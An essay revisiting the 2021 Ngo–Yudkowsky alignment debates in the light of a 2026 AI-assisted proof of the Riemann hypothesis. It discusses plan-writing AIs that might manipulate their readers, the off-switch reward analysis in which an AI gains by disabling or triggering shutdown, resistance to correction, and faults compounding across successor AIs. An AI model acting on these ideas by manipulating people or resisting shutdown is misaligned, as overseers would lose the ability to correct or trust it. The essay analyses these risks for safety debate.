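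The proof came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Alpöge supplied an early combination of ideas and steered the work towards it, and Claude did much of the work that followed. Alpöge released the proof in Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported checking all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, without finding an error. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

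Few people had expected it so soon. Williams (2026) recounted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Professional forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem, one of a set with million-dollar prizes, would be solved by the end of the year. Yudkowsky's 2021 comment has held up much better than these forecasts, though he gave no date or probability. This doesn't support his position over Ngo's, because Ngo had expected the same thing.

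Yudkowsky nevertheless took the news badly. In comments that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he called this theorem the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that can enrich it further. The theorem was already a symbol of danger because of an old thought experiment, described in LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* and possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the whole solar system into computers to do so.

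The two reactions are compatible, since a canary is useful only if it gives warning before the danger arrives, but Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed. In 2021 he contrasted the Riemann hypothesis with problems that mattered for survival. In 2026 he argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This may be partly because the prover he thought relatively safe in 2021 was a specialist trained by self-play, while Claude is a general-purpose model.

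It is hard to tell whether the proof involved deep thinking in Yudkowsky's sense. Tao had said in March that a solution would probably require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas, which sounds like what Yudkowsky thought shallow systems could not provide. But *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives the length of the explanation as more than 250,000 pages, which might suggest a huge number of small steps. Mathematicians had only begun to study the argument in late November.

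Yudkowsky had described something like the second possibility in the October debate. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start writing reasonable science papers that were actually correct, and he still said "largely 'nope'" for a GPT-5 with the same design and more training. When he considered any possible use of shallow methods five years later, he could not absolutely rule out a system that did science by having "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", but he would suspect that it had learned something deep along the way.

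On 6 October 2026, five years after that conversation, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI. Häggström thought this was arguably the greatest upheaval in the history of mathematics, until the Riemann proof rivalled it. Machines can therefore write large numbers of good research papers, at least in mathematics, which is far beyond GPT-3's rearranged sentences. It is now very hard to argue that systems descended from GPT-3 cannot reach the level of a village idiot, unless one says that they have since become deep. Yudkowsky can say this because he had doubted that more layers alone would be enough, and developers have since added much training by trial and error. But he and Ngo had not agreed on how to recognise depth, so his theory could fit either result.

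There is less evidence for science outside mathematics. In the same debate, both men expected mathematics to need less depth than science, and Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if keeping up with the most advanced mathematics were harder than inventing nanotechnology. No AI has designed a working nanofactory, so the order of events so far fits what they both expected.

### One model, many abilities

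Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, interpreted the proof much as Ngo might have in 2021. Snider thought it lucky that superhuman research had arrived before broad real-world autonomy, because the companies had been trying to produce both. He also praised Claude as trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks. A commenter asked how this kind of research differed from autonomy, other than by not involving a robot. The question was a fair one because Ngo's safe experimenter was supposed to lose track of its work after about a week, and an AI that can carry on for weeks no longer has that limitation. Developers had a strong incentive to remove it, since customers will pay more for an agent that finishes long jobs.

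Williams suggested that the ability to solve such problems might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so an AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof does not settle this, because Claude was never limited to mathematics. Snider remembered it as a nice but dim chatbot, and the version that found the proof also helped Alpöge write it out in Lean, which takes programming as well as mathematics.

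Claude's range of abilities is little evidence that skill in mathematics carries over to other fields, because Anthropic trained it for conversation and coding as well as mathematics. To test Yudkowsky's claim, someone would have to train a system on mathematics alone until it was far better than people, and then see what else it could do. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is a small step towards such a test. It learned only from computer-generated geometry problems, came close to the standard of an Olympiad gold medallist in geometry, and can do nothing else. That gives Ngo's view some support, but AlphaGeometry is much too weak to settle the question, since Yudkowsky expected trouble only from systems with a high level of mathematical ability.

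The leading companies have not put their main effort into AI limited to mathematics or science. They found that general models could do the mathematics, and most customers want general models. Ngo may have been right that a superhuman mathematician could be harmless, but the first ones came from companies with little reason to keep them limited. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the profitable skills would be the troublesome ones, although commercial choices would explain it even if his theory of intelligence were wrong.

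An AI asked for a machine-readable proof of a very hard theorem now has a fair chance of producing one, which was the ability in Yudkowsky's story about the aliens. No one has found a theorem that would achieve what the aliens' bargain did. Yudkowsky thought the ability to design nanosystems could save the world, but those designs lack the quick, certain checks that have made AI so strong in mathematics. In October 2021 he described real tests in that field as expensive and simulation as "impossibly expensive". If that is still true, success with proofs is little direct evidence of how soon an AI could design such machines, or of whether it could do so without learning about the people around it.

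## Would an AI that only writes plans be safer?

People could limit what an AI does as well as what it knows. On 8 September 2021 Ngo imagined an AI that makes far better plans than any person but only writes them down, leaving people to decide whether to carry them out. Later that day he described a planner for hypothetical situations. Given a situation, real or not, and a goal, it outputs a plan that leads from one to the other.

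Such a planner would not need to want anything to happen. Ngo compared it to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see, which recognises objects without trying to bring anything about. He asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky thought the question showed that he himself had not got across what he meant by consequentialism.

### Cats, time machines and rule books

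In the logs, consequentialism means searching for an action whose result scores well. If f(x) is the result of action x, and s(f(x)) is that result's score, the search looks for an x that makes s(f(x)) large. The definition does not specify how the search works or whether anything is consciously planning.

A cat hunting mice is a simple case. The cat moves differently depending on where the mouse runs but often catches it, so something must be selecting its movements for where they lead. Ngo suggested that this selection happens somewhere between the visual cortex and the part of the brain that controls movement. Yudkowsky warned that someone who inspected the brain piece by piece might never find it. When a cat misses a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly, and these changes add up to better hunting. Yudkowsky called the cat a "baby consequentialist" because cats do not obviously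 imagine plans in domains they have never encountered.

His other illustration doesn't involve a mind. In the early 2000s he wrote an unpublished story about a time machine in a universe where only self-consistent histories can happen. The machine's builders die because, if they lived, they would prevent the events that the time loop requires. He later turned the idea into the "outcome pump", an imaginary device that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. If its owner wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, a gas main may explode, killing her and throwing her clear. The device has no malice, and an explosion is just one way to produce that outcome.

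Yudkowsky told Ngo that a superintelligence would be much weaker than such a machine, because it could not pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery. But he thought people would understand the danger better if they stopped imagining a mind. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search for ways to make paperclips will find it.

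Unlike the outcome pump, which selects from everything that could possibly happen, a trained AI selects from whatever its training has led it to consider. So Ngo asked why developers couldn't train a search that had blind spots or always followed certain rules. Three days earlier he had suggested that obedience might be as natural a goal for an AI as making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to achieve, because the world is complicated. A rule book that did as well as a good planner would need an unmanageable number of entries saying what to do after each observation. He thought people write regulations for bureaucrats mostly because they don't trust the bureaucrats to pursue a goal honestly.

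Ngo agreed that rules could not replace planning and said his claim had been too general. Tallinn, who was following the discussion, gave a better argument for rules. People can predict a rule-follower more easily, so they accept some loss of competence in return for being able to trust it. Many people would gladly accept the same tradeoff in a very powerful planner.

### Is the danger in the planner or in the plan?

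Yudkowsky's reply to the proposal began with how the AI chooses which plans to write. He argued that if its training rewards plans that people approve, it is searching for outputs that get people to press "approve", and a good plan is only one way to do that. Ngo had predicted this part of the reply.

Even if the builders avoid that problem and the AI writes plans that work, a plan still steers the world towards a particular outcome when people follow it. Yudkowsky said the consequentialism lay in the work, not in the system that did it, so a planner without it would be like "nonwet water". If a superintelligence designed a nanomachine, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person read the DNA sequence and retype it into an email to the laboratory.

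Yudkowsky agreed that Ngo's hypothetical planner, an AI that cares only about solving hypothetical problems, was a coherent thing to try to build. He said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because it would not be trying to change the real world. But he had doubts about whether training would produce one. Natural selection rewarded people for having descendants but did not produce people who care only about that, and training on hypothetical problems might likewise not produce an AI that cares only about hypothetical problems. A plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the imagined situation might also do so in the real one. Someone could also type in a description of the real world, and the AI would then be planning for real without any change to the program.

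Soares remarked that some listeners would protest that writing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference, but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command" away from being the dangerous system. This was a good guess about what people would do. About two weeks after GPT-4's release, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that had the model write a plan, carry out the steps and then plan again. AutoGPT usually got stuck, so it is little evidence of how dangerous the plans were, but it suggests that if a planner is available to the public, someone will soon make it carry out its plans. Yudkowsky's objection has less force against one careful laboratory, and his own scenario begins with a few laboratories that are able to hold back.

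Ngo also proposed letting the AI output only a short, broad description of its plan, which would give it less room to manipulate the reader. Yudkowsky wrote him such a program, which printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" His point was that a short plan is either one people could have thought of already or one that took a lot of thinking they cannot see. In November he described to Shah what that kind of thinking might produce, which was megabytes of instructions for small manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place. No human could check what all those instructions were for.

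But checking a plan is often much easier than inventing one. A weak chess player can follow a winning combination he would never have found. If each step of some plan to end the acute risk period made sense to the people who had to take it, human review would help a lot. Yudkowsky knew of no such plan, and Ngo was not proposing one at this point in the conversation. Ngo said he was only trying to get clearer about consequentialism.

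The argument resumed by email on 6 November, when Shah circulated a draft summary of the debate. The draft said that Yudkowsky thought an AI which states plans without executing them "might be an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky rejected even this. He wrote that it was not a significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world when humans carried them out, and that if the plans were too weak for that, the AI was no more useful than a rock. This sounds harsher than what he had said in September. The two statements are compatible if his September concession applied only to an AI that really cared about nothing but hypothetical situations, and the email applied to any AI whose builders had simply not connected it to anything.

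Shah thought human involvement did help. A written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to notice where it is leading. Writing such a plan takes more intelligence than causing extinction by acting directly, so an AI that only writes plans might stay safe up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act needs.

Shah also suspected that Yudkowsky's position had an absurd consequence. If every plan powerful enough to matter is dangerous no matter who writes it, then Shah himself, given enough extra intelligence, could not write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens able to correct it. When he put this to the others on 7 November, Soares answered that he would be capable of it but not motivated. Yudkowsky similarly said that he could help the Babyeaters, aliens in one of his stories who eat their own children, on those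 terms for a large enough bribe, but he wouldn't want to.

A powerful plan can be safe if its author means well. Shah wrote the next day that he had misunderstood the claim that the plan itself is dangerous. He now took it to mean that reading a plan adds no safety when a hostile superintelligence has chosen it to look convincing. Soares agreed that anyone with a powerful AI that only wrote correctable plans for a given goal would have solved most of the problem. He thought the hard part was getting a powerful optimiser to aim at that, or at anything else its builders chose. These clarifications make Yudkowsky's position easier to believe, but less striking than "nonwet water" suggested. An AI that only writes plans still needs to be aligned, though nothing about plans themselves rules out a safe one.

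### Ninety-nine per cent and one per cent

Ngo did not think training could remove every trace of manipulation from an AI's plans. He accepted that solving a problem and influencing the people who will act on the solution are not different in kind, but he thought an AI might do much more of one than the other. He asked whether training could get systems only somewhat beyond human ability to spend 99 per cent of their time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan.

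Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good. He said the sharp line between the two existed in Ngo's mind but not in the AI's. He argued that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal even if it spent only 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. That share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought that doing a certain thing would kill them.

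Ngo's 1 per cent was the share of an AI's thinking spent on manipulation, while Yudkowsky's was the share spent on murder. A consultant who spends 1 per cent of a forty-hour week, or 24 minutes, considering how to get a client to take her advice is not very dangerous. But 1 per cent can be a lot of thinking for a fast AI. If it did the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking about nanosystems, 1 per cent would be ten years, which is plenty of time to work out how to deceive someone. Whether that is lethal depends on what the AI is trying to do in those ten years, and Ngo hoped training would keep its aims fairly harmless.

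On 10 September Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as believing that "no training regime" would produce the 99-to-1 split. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant the training regimes that people come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world. His objection is therefore as much to the limited time available as to the idea itself.

Ngo added that the earliest systems above human level would matter most, and that people are far from pure consequentialists. How single-mindedly people pursue goals, he argued, depends a good deal on the culture they grew up in. An early AGI might be just as far from pure consequentialism, in ways its developers could influence. Yudkowsky replied that these oddities are specific to people, and that an AI may well not share them even if its developers try to train them in.

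### Lasers, fog and mirrors

Soares was not sure that Yudkowsky's point had got across, so he restated it in his notes of 12 September. He asked readers to imagine a plan for becoming rich and admired by founding a company. Most such plans fail. A plan that succeeded nearly every time, whatever competitors and customers did, would need ways to detect problems and get round them. Following it would mean repeatedly correcting course towards one result, whoever or whatever had written it. Soares said the same of an arrangement in which people and an AI revise the plan together as events unfold, which he also counted as a plan as long as it works.

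He built on Yudkowsky's comparison with a laser, whose light waves all move in step. The parts of an effective plan line up in the same way, while those of a clumsy plan work against one another, like light from an ordinary bulb going in every direction. To hit a small, distant target, the plan must also be able to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it if something reflects it.

This causes trouble for corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. MIRI's index of the logs quotes Soares as writing that shutting the AI down "is like scattering the laser", while changing its goals is like putting mirrors in the way. The builders want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and said it explained why corrigibility was "moderately strongly contrary" to making powerful plans, rather than just a separate feature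 that someone had to remember to add.

A guided missile has no representation of its operators, so it can't treat them as an obstacle. This makes it a weak counterexample, even though it corrects for wind and still obeys a command to abort. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on 5 November, mocking proposals that rely on a system too limited to imagine anything it has not experienced. Such a system won't learn to avoid shutdown if its developers never let it learn from being shut down, but a system that can plan for new situations could work out for itself that shutdown is a problem.

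The conflict is hard to remove by adjusting the AI's rewards. Suppose an AI scores outcomes, and expects 10 points if it carries on and 3 if someone presses the off switch. It can gain up to 7 points by disabling the switch. If the builders raise the reward for being switched off to 15, it can gain 5 by getting someone to press the switch. If they instead compensate the AI so that both outcomes are always worth the same, it has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to keep it working. Some versions of this scheme also make the AI behave as though nobody will ever press the switch, so it would bet at terrible odds that it won't be switched off.

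MIRI's researchers had worked on this for years and had published a paper on corrigibility in 2015. Soares told Shah that they had tried to show that the conflict was only superficial and had failed. Each scheme gave the AI a motive to get itself shut down, beliefs that someone could exploit, or no corrigibility at all. Yudkowsky described workshops where a roomful of people had spent several days proposing ever more complicated designs, none of which worked. These failures are evidence that the problem is hard, though few people had tried to solve it and nobody had proved it impossible. Shah doubted that an AGI had to be too coherent for corrigibility to work, which he gave as one reason for his relative optimism.

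### Five oranges for two apples

Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean the way the parts of an effective plan fit together. In his notes, Soares gave an example of a plan that lacks it, which is to trade 5 oranges for 2 apples and then trade the 2 apples for 4 oranges. Each round loses an orange, so someone who started with 20 oranges would have 4 oranges and no apples after sixteen rounds.

The plan's trades imply inconsistent values for an apple. Let v be the number of oranges an apple is worth to the trader. Giving up 5 oranges for 2 apples makes sense only if v is above 2.5, while giving up 2 apples for 4 oranges makes sense only if v is below 2. No v satisfies both conditions, so a trader with a consistent value for apples would refuse at least one of the trades, and would refuse both if v were 2.25.

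A range of mathematical theorems show, roughly, that an agent that never throws away something it wants in this way behaves as though it gave each outcome a value, weighted the values by how likely the outcomes were, and chose the action with the highest total. This rule is called expected utility maximisation. Yudkowsky argued that training an AI to succeed at hard problems will tend to remove self-defeating behaviour piece by piece, which will push the AI towards the rule even if nobody intends it. Soares expected this to happen much as training tends to give an AI true beliefs.

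The example doesn't establish what the trader should want, since a price of a hundred oranges per apple is as coherent as a price of one. Soares stressed this because it was part of his worry. If an AI's plan was clever enough to force history in some direction, he could be confident that its parts worked together, but not at all confident about the direction.

It doesn't prove that the trader has goals in any interesting sense, either. Someone trying to get rid of his oranges would be right to make both trades, and so would someone who needed apples on Monday for a guest who had left by Tuesday. An observer can always make behaviour look consistent by choosing a goal that fits it. Even a robot that lies on the floor twitching can be described as maximising twitches. Coherence becomes worrying only when an agent wants something fairly simple and lasting in the outside world, and the theorems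 don't show that a capable AI will be like that. Yudkowsky expected it because he thought difficult work requires it, which is a claim about AI rather than a mathematical result.

### What does the theory predict?

Ngo questioned that claim on 14 September. He began with recursive self-improvement, an older idea of Yudkowsky's in which an AI keeps making itself smarter. Yudkowsky had relied heavily on this idea in his debate with Hanson, but AI had since advanced a long way without such self-improvement. Ngo suspected that consequentialism, though perhaps correct about the most advanced systems, would likewise be a poor guide to the ones that would matter first.

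Yudkowsky answered that he had been right about how a sufficiently capable AI could improve itself, but that companies had first got results in a more boring way, by using thousands of chips. Ngo pointed out that anyone who forecasts from such an argument also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly. This seems to favour Ngo, because the forecast that led to Yudkowsky's pessimism assumes that nothing will make his argument about consequentialism irrelevant.

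Ngo then asked what expected utility had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky gave everyday examples: people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, that person will look for another. Ngo objected that everyone knew this already. Yudkowsky said the same was true of evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. Nobody finds that prediction impressive, he argued, but people might not have enjoyed sex, and the theory explains why they do. He thought it unreasonable to expect a long record of new predictions because there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it more worrying that the theory had predicted nothing new about either.

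Ngo put the objection more clearly in public comments that November. He was not sure that consequentialism was definite enough to yield predictions. When Yudkowsky said that something followed from it, Ngo felt as he would if the investor George Soros said that something followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory that investors' beliefs change markets. Ngo wanted new predictions because they help to distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was applying a standard suited to Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers used to find Neptune. He thought consequentialism was more like arithmetic or probability, and that the proper question was whether real AI systems would end up close to it.

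This question is hard to answer because the concept of consequentialism stretches so easily. On 14 September Ngo had brought up an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money. Yudkowsky thought that either honour could be seen as helping the agent towards some goal, or optimisation for other goals would not have produced it. Ngo said that people often don't experience such concepts as a means to anything. Yudkowsky called that a defect in how people see themselves, not a departure from consequentialism. If he can always answer this way, it is hard to imagine any behaviour that would count against his view.

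Soares thought several of Ngo's questions had missed their target, and in the log of 18–20 September he tried to sharpen them. He contrasted two hypotheses. The first is that intelligence has a deeply general core that will determine what happens in practice. The second is that there is no such core, or developers won't find it, or the important events will happen before they do. The success of systems like GPT-3 looked like evidence for the second. Yudkowsky also had to claim much more than that very intelligent systems are coherent, because his argument had to cover the *least* capable system that could make a difference to humanity's survival. A theory that people can safely apply that widely, such as the conservation of momentum, usually turns out to have surprising uses in many areas, and consequentialism had not produced such uses.

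This is the best statement of the objection in the logs, although it comes from someone who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky. Soares added that he did not think Yudkowsky's confidence rested on the concept alone. If Soares was right, Ngo was holding the concept to a higher standard than necessary, but he still had not heard what else Yudkowsky's confidence was based on.

### Are today's models coherent?

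Yudkowsky made one prediction about AI that researchers can now test. He said on 14 September that a large neural network trained until it could solve many new kinds of problem would tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to decide between plans. In other words, it would come to act on something like expected utility without anyone having designed it to.

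The first results seemed to support him. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger language models have more consistent preferences. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that larger models' preferences are more often transitive, which means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Their choices also better fit a statistical model that gives each option a value plus random noise, and come closer to the expected-utility rule. This consistency seems to appear as models grow, without direct training for it.

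Later work makes the pattern look weaker. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the details of the choices they gave models to test whether a model's response to one set of reasons helps predict its response to another. Even the most capable models were significantly incoherent, and coherence did not seem to increase with ability. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have overstated models' coherence. They did find that models were less incoherent when they had time to reason before answering, and Yudkowsky could fairly point out that reasoning also makes models good at hard problems.

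Choosing between options on a questionnaire is also very different from pursuing a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the measured preferences of a range of recent models did not become incentives that guided their behaviour. The study left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and goals might still appear in settings it did not test. But its results suggest that a model can state a preference for one outcome quite consistently and still do little to bring it about.

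Ngo's hypothetical planner was supposed to work out how to reach a goal without being driven by one. Claude's weeks of work on the Riemann hypothesis suggest that a model can keep a long piece of work on course even if its values are not very coherent. Yudkowsky and Soares expected coherent work and coherent values to go together in a system powerful enough for a pivotal act. They could still be right, since no existing model is known to be that powerful, but the connection is looser in today's models than their argument would suggest.

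It may not stay loose, because developers have reasons to tighten it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* notes that the personas of current models drift during long conversations and long tasks, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them. Developers already train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their measure could one day serve as a reward for making agents more coherent. Much like Tallinn in his argument for rules, they reason that a system is hard to trust when its behaviour in one case does little to predict its behaviour in the next. If Soares's laser analogy is right, this training should also make models harder to correct or shut down, which researchers could check by comparing a model before and after the training.

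## Could AI do the alignment research instead?

An AI might run that comparison itself, and alignment research was the first use of AI that Ngo proposed in the debate. In the first session, on 5 September 2021, he suggested discussing the pivotal act "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". He expected AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower jobs such as alignment research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. On this view, there would be a period when AIs could work out how to align their successors but had no inclination to take over.

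Yudkowsky replied that this would take "extreme levels of alignment", and that anyone who could do it safely should perform an easier pivotal act first. He thought an AI that designed nanosystems would be lethally dangerous. An AI asked to solve alignment would have to "write AI code for us" and "model human psychology in tremendous detail", and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanosystems.

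He did not explain the ranking at length, but there are plausible reasons for it. An AI that writes code for other AIs can pass on its own mistakes or aims to them. An AI that understands in detail how people think can also predict what would fool them. An AI that designs molecular machines could in principle do its job without either skill.

These tasks seemed safer to Ngo because they involved "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call it. He thought an intellectual problem was dangerous when solving it required an AI to think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find. He expected that the first usable alignment solution, if there ever was one, would be 98 per cent keeping the AI away from dangerous subjects it didn't need, and 2 per cent letting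 it think about one such subject without finding a strategy that killed everybody. An AI that did alignment research would be hard to keep safe this way, since it would have to think about minds and AI constantly.

Ngo regarded alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky said it was not like that at all, "except in the sense that it has science in it", and that this might be the real crux. He thought solving alignment was so far from printing out proofs that he could not summarise Ngo's position without making a straw man of it. Later in the same session, according to the log of their conversation, Ngo admitted that he kept saying "alignment research" without being very specific about it. They never returned to the question of what the research would consist of, and Shah raised it again two months later.

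### The chicken and the egg

On 8 September Yudkowsky added a shorter objection. Having an AI build an aligned AI was "full-blown chicken-and-egg", he said, because the first AI would have to be fully aligned already. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to align a very capable AI.
2. An AI that could work out how to do it would itself have to be very capable.
3. People would therefore need the methods they were hoping to get from this AI before they could safely use it.

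The objection is serious but not quite a proof, because "very capable" need not mean the same level of ability each time. Suppose that present methods keep an AI safe up to level 50 on some scale of ability, and that an AI at level 45 can find methods that work up to level 60. People could then use an AI at level 55 to look for methods that work up to level 75, and so on. No AI in this chain has to be as capable as the systems it helps to align.

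Using each AI to help align a more capable one fails if the next step requires an AI that people can't yet align. If alignment methods work up to capability level 60, but only a level-70 AI can improve them, people must either stay at 60 or risk using the level-70 AI. Yudkowsky expected this problem at the first step, since he thought any AI capable enough to help would be beyond the level people could handle.

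The chain can also fail without anyone noticing. A slightly faulty helper may recommend a method that gives its successor the same fault or a worse one. Anthropic has since described this danger in its own plans. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company considered a future in which AI improves itself, limited only by computing power, and counted whether alignment could be solved in that case among its greatest uncertainties. It feared that occasional faults could compound from one AI to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people could no longer control the AIs.

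### Shah's summary

On 6 November 2021, Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary meant for his newsletter on alignment research. He listed Ngo's ideas, beginning with narrow AI systems that would do better alignment research, and gave Yudkowsky's reply to that idea as "plausible, but seems unlikely".

Yudkowsky replied that this was "just not plausible". He argued that an AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because the work is so powerful, and that doing it in some particular narrow way would not change that. Asking a system weak enough to be safe to do a task powerful enough to save the world was, he said, nearly always "asking for nonwet water", a phrase he had used about planners in September. He called alignment research an extreme case of this.

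Shah said he took the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky himself, who had called something similar one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Yudkowsky was describing an AI that designed nanosystems and never learned enough to notice people, not an AI that did alignment research. The mistake is understandable, since Shah was condensing several hours of chat, but it made Yudkowsky sound more open to Ngo's proposal than he was. Shah offered a new sentence, and *Alignment Newsletter #171* (Alignment Newsletter Podcast, January 2022) used nearly the same wording. In this version, Yudkowsky replies that any AI that helps enough with alignment research to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous.

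Ngo also wanted to correct the term "narrow AI", because he meant any system without literally world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a fairly general AI that only answered questions. He pointed out that people are general intelligences too, and not all of them are capable of destroying the world. He suggested describing Yudkowsky as talking about a level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, and himself as talking about what people could do with systems less general or less agentic than that.

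Ngo rejected another part of Shah's draft, in which he claimed that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world, so it would still matter who had the AI even if he was right about the AI itself.

Since his definition of a weaker system is one that can't take over the world, Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement was about whether any such system could do enough alignment research to matter. Shah wrote that he wished they had spent more of the debate on this, because it seemed to him "a major crux". He expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to gradually deepen into the kind of planning Yudkowsky worried about, which would leave a long period when useful systems were available. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

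### Two thresholds

Shah agreed that AI capable of high-impact plans was coming and that this was frightening. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and gave three reasons in the same email.

His first reason was that a safeguard can be useful without solving the problem, if it raises the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. He gave Ngo's proposals as examples, including the AI that writes plans for people to carry out. He also thought an AI's goals might turn out good enough to avoid catastrophe without much alignment work. And he expected people to coordinate to some extent and leave the riskiest things undone. (Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how much to expect of governments here.)

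The argument about safeguards compares two levels of ability. At one of them, the safeguards stop working. At the other, an AI can help enough to end the acute risk period, whether by solving alignment or in some other way. People are in a good position if they reach the level of sufficient help first. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Situation | Safeguards fail at | AI help is enough at | What people reach first |
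|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any safeguards | 80 | 100 | Danger |
| Partial safeguards | 110 | 100 | Enough help |
| Partial safeguards that also make the AI less useful | 110 | 120 | Danger |

Shah could agree with Yudkowsky that none of these safeguards would hold against a superintelligence and still be more hopeful, because they only have to hold for long enough. But he would have had to show that a set of partial safeguards can close the gap without making the AI much worse at its job. For example, an AI that may output only short answers is easier to check, but it is probably also worse at research. Yudkowsky thought the gap was far too wide for such safeguards, though neither of them had a way to measure it.

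Shah called his first two reasons "non-trivially probable", which is vague but enough for his argument. If each had a 30 per cent chance of preventing extinction, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. These are not Shah's figures, and the two reasons are probably not independent, but the example shows that someone can think each is likely to fail and still be much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

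### What would the helper do all day?

That afternoon Yudkowsky asked Shah to describe concretely how a safely narrow AI could help with alignment research. His theory was that optimists seldom do this because they can imagine a different system for each question. Asked about power, they can briefly imagine the AI handing over full instructions for building nanotechnology and call it very powerful, then, asked about safety, imagine it giving a mathematician a hint and call it very safe. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who had to describe a single system would find that it could not be both very powerful and very safe.

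Shah did not think this applied to him. He had the same complaint about stories of doom, he said. He had no trouble with the part where a misaligned AI invents a pathogen or nanotechnology. What he never heard in any detail was how people had built the AI and why it had ended up misaligned. But he did answer the question, with three jobs for an AI assistant:

- It could examine another neural network, run experiments on it and give its artificial neurons names that people understand, such as a short phrase or a picture.
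- It could work out how those neurons function together and rewrite the whole network as a readable computer program.
- It could search for inputs that make the network do something people would rate as bad, so that developers could train the network on those cases or use them as a test.

Shah doubted that any of this needed a very general AI. The assistant would mainly have to be good at connecting activity inside a neural network with human concepts. He also mentioned more ordinary help, such as reviewing the literature and writing papers faster.

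Yudkowsky first argued that if literature reviews were enough to save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them. If nobody could spend that much usefully, he said, nobody could collect the data to train an AI to do them either. He often answered proposals for weak uses of AGI by suggesting that people start the work immediately, without AGI. Shah thought spending $50 million on good personal assistants for researchers wasn't crazy, but agreed it was not the main thing.

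Yudkowsky took the other three ideas more seriously. He had thought of similar ones and would have liked to try them. But he estimated that about 5 per cent of such ideas work, so testing sixty would produce three that worked, and he did not expect three to be enough. He thought better transparency would give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to make the systems stop. Shah pointed out that his third proposal did change the system, because developers would train it on the bad cases. He expected Yudkowsky to call this playing tricks with the training objective, and Yudkowsky had already described it in similar terms.

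By this point Yudkowsky and Shah had separated three meanings of "AI helps with alignment." The AI might be so clever that it could hand people a textbook from the future, which Yudkowsky considered powerful enough but lethal. It might do literature reviews, which would be safe but far too weak. Or it might help with the kind of transparency work that researchers were already planning. Shah said he definitely meant the transparency work and found the distinction useful, but that it was evidently not the crux. Both could picture the same assistant doing the same job, but they disagreed about how hard the remaining problem would be.

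The next day, Soares doubted that "alignment difficulty" was the right name for what divided them. As he understood Yudkowsky, using AI to make neural networks more transparent "was always the plan" but did not address the problems that worried Yudkowsky. He challenged Shah to describe those problems in a way Yudkowsky would accept. Shah replied that the main one was getting an AI to care about what people really want. Nobody can train on that directly, he said, and even if they could, the AI might learn some other goal that matched it during training but diverged from it later, such as when the AI was building a nanosystem. Soares called this "passable", though it left out that the first real failure would tend to kill everyone.

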